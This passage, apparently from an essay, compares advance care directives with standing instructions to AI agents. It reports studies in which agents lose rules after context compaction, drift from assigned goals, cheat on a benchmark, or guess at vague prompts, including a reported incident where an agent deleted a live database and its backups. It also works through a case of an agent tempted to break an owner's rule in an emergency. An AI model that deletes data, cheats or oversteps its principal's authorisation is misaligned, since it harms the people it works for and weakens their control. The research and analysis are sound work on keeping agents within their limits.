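Wang and colleagues then tested 15 instructions that limit how an agent works. They inserted each into 50 long conversations from each of three sources and had several systems summarise the conversations. On average, only 17 per cent of the instructions survived. Many more survived in short conversations, about 90 per cent at 10,000 tokens in one set. Telling the model that an instruction was important helped, but no summariser kept more than 38 per cent in the test of different phrasings.

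In Chen's main experiment, seven models never broke a rule while they could see it, but broke it in 30 per cent of cases after one compaction. The rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When given no rule at all, the models did the forbidden thing in 47 per cent of cases. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. When Chen cut the summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent.

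The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. In a smaller test, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 per cent of cases when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's. There were only 15 cases of each. A principal who chooses a careful model might still have instructions summarised by a less careful one.

Compaction mostly increases violations of rules that a model would not follow by default. Violations of company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, rose by 50 points. Violations of widely shared safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by 6 points, because models often refuse such requests without being told. Preserving an instruction's exact terms therefore matters most when the instruction is unusual, just as a directive matters most for a patient with unusual wishes.

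Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on longer tasks. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a command-line program. Three rules barred them from copying the original, using the internet or deriving their version from the original. The prompt for each summary asked the agents to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 still left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Across the models, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 by the tenth.

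For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, more frequent compaction barely affected scores. An agent can recover its progress by reading the files it has written, but not the rules, which were only in the conversation. A developer who looked only at the scores would not notice that the rules were missing. The missing rules did not explain why some agents cheated, because they began cheating before the first compaction.

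In 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code, Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81 per cent of users' instructions, far more than in Wang and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues used mostly smaller open-weight models and gave each instruction only once, at the start of a long and sometimes unrelated conversation. In the Claude Code sessions, summaries dropped 6 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 per cent of instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An instruction such as Yue's falls into the last two groups.

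### Vague instructions and whether agents ask

An agent given an incomplete instruction can ask what its principal meant. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether coding agents notice when they need to ask. They took 500 well-described software problems and had GPT-4o rewrite each one with important details missing. Each agent received one of the two versions at random and could question a simulated user who had the full description.

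The researchers varied how strongly they encouraged the agent to ask questions. The table compares a neutral prompt, in which they told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, with a strong one, in which they told it that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Asked nothing about an incomplete task (neutral prompt) | Asked nothing about an incomplete task (strong prompt) | Asked about a complete task (strong prompt) |
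|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Llama's low figure in the second column is misleading, because under the strong prompt it asked about almost every task. Only Claude Sonnet 4 asked about most of the incomplete tasks and few of the complete ones. Asking questions was useful. In a separate test that required it, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89 per cent as many problems as it did with the full description.

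Newer models still differ widely in how often they ask the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 incomplete office tasks each, with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 used it in 52 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the two models that asked had already taken 43 and 50 per cent of their actions before their first question, which would have been too late to prevent a deletion among those actions.

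*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do instead of asking. It describes a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company whose systems were used by car-rental businesses that relied on them. An agent was reportedly working on the company's test system when it deleted the live database and its backups. The user had meant the task to cover only the test system, but the instruction did not enforce that limit.

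Ji and colleagues wrote 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code, and varied how clearly each prompt stated the action, the target and the possible damage. They ran the resulting 2,208 prompts on Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, with no human approving each step. When the agents acted, they affected the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 56 to 68 per cent of runs, depending on the agent and model. Most wrong targets came from phrases such as "the old one", which could refer to several items. Signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system barely made the agents more hesitant.

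These rates show how agents tend to handle vague prompts, and here they mostly guessed. A doctor who can't tell which leg a surgical note refers to would be expected to stop. Only one prompt in 32 was fully explicit, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

Asking may also do little to protect a principal's limits. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. Making the goal unclear or removing it lowered completion by 57 percentage points. Doing the same to the constraints lowered completion by only 2 points, but it lowered compliance with the intended constraints by 73 points.

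Part of that fall is unavoidable, since the relevant rule was missing in half of these runs. But the result also explains why such gaps are hard to notice. An agent that lacks a clear goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, while one that lacks a clear limit can finish the job without asking. Huang and colleagues estimated that answering the questions agents did ask would get much of the unfinished work done but prevent few of the violations.

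### Old instructions in new situations

A clear instruction can fail to fit the case at hand. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes one version of this problem, in which an agent follows an outdated project file even though the code has changed. The harness makes this mistake easy because it loads the old file into every session as prominently as a current one.

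*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) lists related situations that can lead an agent to exceed what its principal authorised. A standing setting may conflict with the current request, or information from another session may look relevant when it is not. In both cases, the agent has to decide whether the earlier words still apply. English judges ask the same question about an advance refusal.

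Researchers have tested how agents respond when their principal replaces one goal with another. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, created a simulation in which an agent manages a share portfolio with a stated goal, such as maximising profit. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used this simulation to have agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make reducing emissions the goal. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although a version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

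The researchers changed the goal in the system prompt without announcing the change, and the rest of the conversation still showed the agent successfully pursuing profit. One could say that the agents that failed to switch disregarded the new goal, since it was in their prompt, but a person who found one altered line at the top of a long file might also follow the rest of the file.

### Keeping to a goal over a long task

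Arike and colleagues mainly studied *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. During the simulation, messages and news pushed the agent towards a competing goal. All the agents they tested drifted to some degree in the more demanding versions. They found evidence that agents repeated earlier patterns more as the conversation grew longer. An agent that has bought the wrong shares several times may therefore buy them again because those purchases are in the conversation.

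Menon and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, all released by the end of 2025. Over 30 steps under pressure, only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted noticeably. The researchers then had the other models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, tended to continue the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. An agent's good record may therefore be weak evidence of how it will behave when it inherits another agent's work.

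Some of what looked like drift came from the wording of the instruction. With a less explicit system prompt, GPT-5-mini often failed to follow the profit goal completely after taking over. It consistently succeeded when the researchers specified that it must use the whole budget, including money already invested in other shares. The same failure would count as disregarding the explicit prompt but as misunderstanding the vaguer one.

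Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told them to put insured patients first. The agents came under pressure as critically ill patients died and messages urged them to treat the sickest first. The researchers counted an agent as drifting whenever it moved a dying uninsured patient ahead of an insured one with a minor complaint. This is a reasonable measure of obedience, but many people would hope an agent given such an instruction would at least stop and ask.

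## Which clinical rules carry over to AI agents

When an earlier instruction does not fit, clinicians may stop to ask, look for the reason behind the instruction, turn to a proxy or follow a signed medical order. An AI agent could do something similar in each case, but its principal is usually in a very different position from a patient who has lost capacity.

### Earlier comparisons

*Meaningful human command* (2023), a chapter about autonomous weapons, considers whether a commander who gives an order in advance can be responsible for what a weapon does later. It compares such orders to advance care directives, which seem to offer a precedent where one person's decision directs others' later actions, someone may die as a result, and the person who decided stays responsible.

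The precedent is weaker than it looks because a patient accepts the risk for herself, while a commander imposes it on other people. The comparison is also about responsibility, not about what to do when an order doesn't fit the situation.

Writers on law and AI have also compared instructions with contracts. *Law Informs Code* (2022) points out that no contract with an AI system can be complete, because training never covers every situation the system will meet. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) suggests filling the gaps with legal standards such as "reasonable". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) favours contracts because they don't depend on an agent being benevolent. But a court usually has time to decide what was reasonable after the event, whereas an agent has to apply the standard while it is acting.

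None of these works applies the clinical rules one by one to an AI agent, so the comparison below is original. It rests on argument rather than trials.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

In an earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI told models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording, but never to pursue goals that the instruction did not state or logically require. For example, a model could advise a user about a difficult colleague but could not message the colleague on its own initiative. If the user's goals were unclear, the model had to keep the expected harm from irreversible mistakes low. If a user asked it to delete old promotional emails, for instance, it should offer to archive them instead.

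The strictest rule in that version required the agent to stay within the scope of its task, meaning what the user had agreed it could do, spend and access. OpenAI allowed no exceptions, even if going outside the scope seemed to be in the user's best interest. In that case, the agent had to tell the user and ask for a wider scope.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version is founded on faithfulness to human intent, which it distinguishes from literal obedience. A model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model should also check with a person who might not endorse her own request on reflection.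 Users can now explicitly override the duty to control side effects, a change thezvi regrets. An owner could presumably use this to give an agent more freedom in an emergency.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, warns that rules often fail to anticipate every situation. Anthropic asks Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and to seek clarification if they are genuinely ambiguous. But it also wants Claude to follow a business's unexplained restriction when there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it. For example, if an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, Claude should assume that the airline does not want to seem to be predicting delays. Anthropic thinks firm rules make most sense where errors would have very serious consequences, where individual judgement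 may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would encourage manipulation.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. OpenAI repeated this when it published the October revision, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### The reserve account

Suppose the owner of a small company uses an AI agent to pay its bills. She has told the agent never to move money from the company's reserve account without her approval. One Friday evening, news sites report that the bank holding the reserve is failing. The agent could transfer the money to the company's account at another bank, but the owner is on a long flight and does not answer.

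An English court considering an advance refusal would ask whether circumstances had arisen that its author did not anticipate and that would have affected her decision. The owner probably did not think about bank failures when she wrote her instruction. Whether the risk of one would have changed her mind depends on why she wrote it. If she wrote it because an employee had once spent the reserve on office furniture, a transfer between the company's own accounts does not threaten what she was protecting. If instead a lender requires the company to keep the reserve at that bank, the transfer could put the company in breach of its loan. If she had read about agents that acted on fake news stories, an alarming headline is the situation she had in mind.

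The owner's phrase "without my approval" suggests that she had imagined good reasons to move the money and wanted to judge them herself, whereas a flat ban would suggest that she had imagined none. The 2015 version of Mrs Cornel's euthanasia request raised the same problem. On this reading, the bank's failure is just another reason for the owner to consider, but she did not foresee that nobody would be able to reach her.

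The test helps interpret the instruction, but letting the agent apply it alone is risky. Almost every situation differs in some way from what a principal imagined, so an agent trying to finish a task can usually find a circumstance the principal didn't anticipate. A doctor who doubts a refusal can ask someone else, but the owner's agent has nobody to ask unless she has arranged it.

Without moving the reserve, the agent can still try to reach the owner on every channel, check how much of the money is covered by deposit insurance, look for confirmation from the bank's regulator, and prepare the transfer so that she can approve it as soon as she lands.

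### How likely the owner's approval would have to be

Suppose that none of this works and the agent has to choose. Let *p* be the probability that the owner, if she knew the facts, would want the transfer. Let *D* be her loss if she would have wanted it and the agent waits, and *L* her loss if she would not have wanted it and the agent moves the money. Waiting has an expected loss of *pD* and moving has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. Moving is therefore better on average when

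*pD* > (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when *p* > *L*/(*L* + *D*).

If *D* is 100,000 and *L* is 20,000, the threshold is 20,000/120,000, or about 0.17. At *p* = 0.2, the expected loss is 20,000 from waiting and 16,000 from moving. Under the formula, the agent should therefore break a clear instruction even though there is an 80 per cent chance that the owner would object.

In *Cruzan*, Chief Justice Rehnquist weighed the two possible mistakes in much the same way. The reasoning is sound, but it omits two things that matter a great deal for an AI agent.

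The agent may estimate *p* badly, partly because it has to judge whether the news is true. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the report is true, and a 60 per cent chance that the owner would want the transfer if it were, *p* is 0.3 and the agent should move the money. If the chance that the report is true is only 20 per cent and the other figure stays the same, *p* is 0.12 and the agent should wait. Someone who wanted the money moved could therefore plant a convincing story, and Anthropic thinks firm rules help to prevent this kind of manipulation.

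The other part of the estimate is about the owner. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which she had not thought to rule out. Its experiment compared agents that knew people's stated preferences with agents that knew their past choices, and measured how often each matched what the person chose. A good match rate on everyday choices would be weak evidence that an agent would choose as its owner would in a bank failure, because the owner has probably never faced one.

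Errors in *p* do not average out, because the agent moves the money only when its estimate is high. Suppose the true value is 0.05 in every alarm, but the agent estimates 0.25 in one alarm out of ten. In that alarm it moves the money, at an expected cost of 19,000 instead of the 5,000 expected from waiting. Even if the other nine estimates are accurate, they do not offset this extra cost, since the agent would have waited in those cases anyway.

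The formula also leaves out the value of knowing that an instruction will hold. The owner may have given the agent access to her accounts only because she believed it would never touch the reserve, and she may have told her lender that it never would. Sim and colleagues report a similar view from a participant who accepted that priorities change with age but still worried about an AI proxy that kept learning, and preferred the stability of a lasting power of attorney or a written directive.

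If breaking the instruction costs the owner an extra *V* in lost reliability, whether or not she would have wanted the transfer, the condition becomes *p* > (*L* + *V*)/(*L* + *D*). The threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.5 when *V* is 40,000, and no probability is high enough when *V* is 100,000 or more. Nobody can measure *V* precisely, but it is probably large for an instruction that contains the word "never".

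The best objection to waiting is that it can destroy the owner's options, while a transfer to another account in the company's name may be easy to reverse. Doctors put patients on ventilators for this reason. If the agent knew that the transfer could be undone without loss, *L* would be close to zero and the case for moving would be strong. But it may not know about the lender, and a mistaken exception would make the owner doubt every other limit she had set. An agent that has only her one sentence should therefore wait, even though this will sometimes lose her 100,000, a risk she can mostly avoid by writing fuller instructions.

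### Deputies, orders and reviews

The simplest addition is to name a person. The owner might write that if she does not answer within two hours, her business partner can approve a transfer. As with a health care proxy, the main advantage is that the partner can decide using up-to-date information.

The owner's partner may not guess her wishes any better than relatives do, but he has the authority to decide and she can hold him responsible. The agent can reach him in seconds and send him her exact words, which avoids some of the problems that leave proxies uninformed at the bedside. It should use contact details she stored beforehand, because a fraudster who plants a news story could also pose as her partner. She should tell him how much freedom he has and whether the lender's conditions are negotiable, much as Sudore and Fried want patients to tell their surrogates.

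She could also write a short order for the emergency she now has in mind, on the model of POLST:

1. Act if the bank's regulator confirms that the bank is in serious difficulty and neither my partner nor I answer within two hours.
2. Transfer only the amount above the deposit insurance limit, and only to the company's account at the second bank.
3. Tell both of us immediately, and do nothing else with the reserve.
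4. This permission ends on 31 December.

An agent can follow this without estimating what the owner wants. The earlier *Model Spec* suggested recording an agent's scope in a similar way, with fields for the tools it may use, the latest time and the maximum cost. The trigger is hard to choose. Official confirmation is more reliable than a headline, but by the time it comes the bank may have stopped all withdrawals. Living wills that apply only when death is imminent can likewise take effect too late. An earlier trigger would protect more of the money but cause more false alarms.

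Periodic review works better for the owner than for a patient, because she doesn't have to imagine being ill. Her instruction depends mainly on facts such as the size of the reserve, the terms of the loan and the health of the bank, and the agent can watch these and ask her to reconsider when one changes. But it should not ask too often. OpenAI warned in 2025 that users who have to confirm trivial steps may start approving everything out of habit.

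Expiry dates need more care, because permissions and prohibitions have opposite effects when they expire. If the permission in the order above lapses, the agent can no longer move the money, but if the original prohibition lapsed, the agent might act as if it could move any amount. OpenAI required every scope to include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. This kind of expiry is safe for the reserve account, because if the owner forgets to renew, she loses the agent's help but the account stays protected.

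### Clauses that bind the owner herself

If the owner distrusts her own judgement in a panic, she could add a clause telling the agent to refuse for 24 hours any transfer from the reserve, even one she orders herself. This is a Ulysses contract for money, and it could protect her from a rash decision or from a caller who frightens her into making one.

A clause in an ordinary message would probably not hold. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level of authority, so the owner could cancel the clause just by giving the order. A company that builds a product on a model can set limits that the product's users cannot change, but an owner who also wrote the agent's system prompt could edit it.

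A lock outside the agent is more reliable. The bank could require a second signature or delay large transfers by a day. OpenAI's Filipino release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), describe a weaker lock of this kind, ChatGPT Wallet. Before an agent pays for anything, the user reviews the seller, the items and the total, then authorises the purchase with her face or fingerprint. This stops an agent from spending without approval, but a frightened owner can still approve the purchase.

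The ethical case for such clauses is also weaker here than in psychiatry. P knows from repeated episodes that mania will make him lose sight of his usual priorities. An owner who calmly changes her mind has not lost sight of hers, and she may have learned something new. An agent that refused to obey her would be treating her as if she lacked capacity.

A better clause would delay the owner without stopping her from cancelling it. For instance, it could let her cancel after a day, or at once if her partner agreed. Dutch patients likewise have to repeat the drafting steps before they can revoke a self-binding directive. Even this clause would harm her during a real bank failure, when she might land, read the news and find that it kept her from saving the reserve.

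An advance instruction to ignore the owner's later objections should never cover an order to stop. If Summer Yue had given her email agent such an instruction, her messages would have had even less effect. Anthropic wants Claude to comply with a genuine request from the company to pause, even if Claude disagrees, because stopping is rarely harmful and the ability to stop a model is an important safeguard. On a smaller scale, an owner also needs to be able to stop their agent.

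### How the owner differs from a patient

Unlike a patient whose living will is in use, the owner can usually speak for herself. She is out of reach for only a few hours, and most agents' principals can be reached sooner. An agent that can ask has little excuse for guessing what its principal wants.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) shows that the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, gives the principal a right of control that assumes she can assess the agent's work, give new instructions and end the arrangement. The agent still has discretion beyond its written instructions, and the law can tolerate this partly because the principal can correct the agent. A patient who has lost capacity cannot correct her doctors, which is a good reason to give her written instructions more weight than those an owner gives an AI agent.

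*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests training agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, so that they ask more often. It also discusses holding agents to a duty of loyalty to their principals when they use discretion. Asking more often would prevent many mistakes in ordinary work, but it doesn't help while the owner is on her flight. A duty of loyalty doesn't settle what to do then either, because a loyal agent could reasonably move the money or leave it.

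The owner can also revise her instruction in a sentence, without a witness. She will see how the agent applied it and can correct the wording before the next emergency. A vague instruction is therefore more acceptable in an agent's settings than in a living will, as long as the first mistake is not ruinous.

One disadvantage is that many copies of the same agent can make the same mistake. Suppose 10,000 companies use an agent that has a 5 per cent chance of misreading a reserve instruction. If each copy erred independently, about 500 companies would be affected. But the copies share a model and read the same news, so it is more likely that nearly all of them will get it right or nearly all will get it wrong. The average number of errors is still 500, but in the worst case nearly all 10,000 companies are affected at once.

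In this example, the copies could make the report true. A sound bank might fail because thousands of agents withdrew money from it within a minute, after each reasonably concluded that its owner would want the money out. The formula counts only one owner's losses, so it leaves out this harm. Doctors make shared mistakes too, as Mirarchi's surveys of living wills showed, but they do not all act in the same minute. An agent's developer can, however, correct a shared error in every copy at once, which nobody can do for the doctors in 34 states.

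### An owner who answers but does not understand

The case is harder if the owner answers her phone from a hospital bed, feverish and confused. The agent explains that the bank may be failing and asks whether to move the reserve. She replies, "Yes, yes, whatever you think." Her reply literally satisfies the instruction, but it isn't the kind of approval she meant when she wrote it.

When a principal seems unable to decide, the problem may be how the question was put. Under English law, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed. An agent should likewise start by explaining the choice in simpler terms. Morrison (2026), in *The Briefing-and-Binding Envelope*, proposes a standard format for putting important decisions to a principal. It includes a summary, the findings, recommendations and a set of options with the reasoning for each, and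 the principal can accept, decline, amend or reject the decision. The proposal is an individual's draft with no official standing. A clear format would help a busy principal more than a feverish one. Wording would still influence the choice, and an agent that writes both the question and the recommendation has considerable power over the answer.

The agent could ask the owner to say in her own words what will happen to the money. If she can't, it should not treat her "yes" as approval for a transfer, but the safest rule is to let even a confused "no" or "stop" prevent one. The agent should not declare her incapable, because it could then use that judgement to set aside any instruction it found inconvenient. It then turns to the partner, and if she never named one, the original instruction stands.

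This protects her against the compliance that often comes with illness, but she could lose the reserve. It also works only if the confusion is short. If the owner has dementia and will not recover, she can no longer supervise the agent or dismiss it, as agency law presupposes she can. Someone with legal authority over her affairs, such as an attorney under a lasting power, then has to decide whether the agent should keep working. Otherwise it might go on paying bills under her old instructions for years with nobody checking it.

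### When waiting breaks the instruction

Waiting is neutral only if nothing happens in the meantime, though it looks like the cautious choice in most of these cases. When someone has refused a treatment that is already under way, delay prolongs the treatment. Carl Gardner's tube feeding, for example, continued throughout the argument over his refusal of it.

The reserve account can produce the same problem. Suppose the owner has also told the agent never to keep more than the insured amount at one bank, and a large customer payment on Friday takes the reserve over that limit. The agent would then break one of her instructions whether it moved the excess or left it. Or suppose the agent set up an automatic transfer months ago that sends each day's takings into the reserve. If the agent pauses to wait for the owner, the transfers will keep putting more of her money into the failing bank.

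Anthropic holds that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. That is right, but an agent also needs to work out what will continue if it does nothing, and whether its principal has forbidden that. In the second case, the agent can suspend the automatic transfer and keep new takings in the company's ordinary account. This takes nothing out of the reserve, and the owner can reverse it with one message. In the first case, the agent can't follow both instructions, so it should choose the breach that is easier to undo and tell her what it did. If it can't tell which is easier to undo, it should leave the reserve alone, since the earlier arguments for waiting still apply.

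Any pause should also have a time limit and a person responsible for ending it. An agent that sends one message on Friday evening and waits until Monday repeats the mistake of the Gardner case, where nobody promptly asked a judge to decide. It should try again when the owner's flight lands, and call her partner in the meantime.
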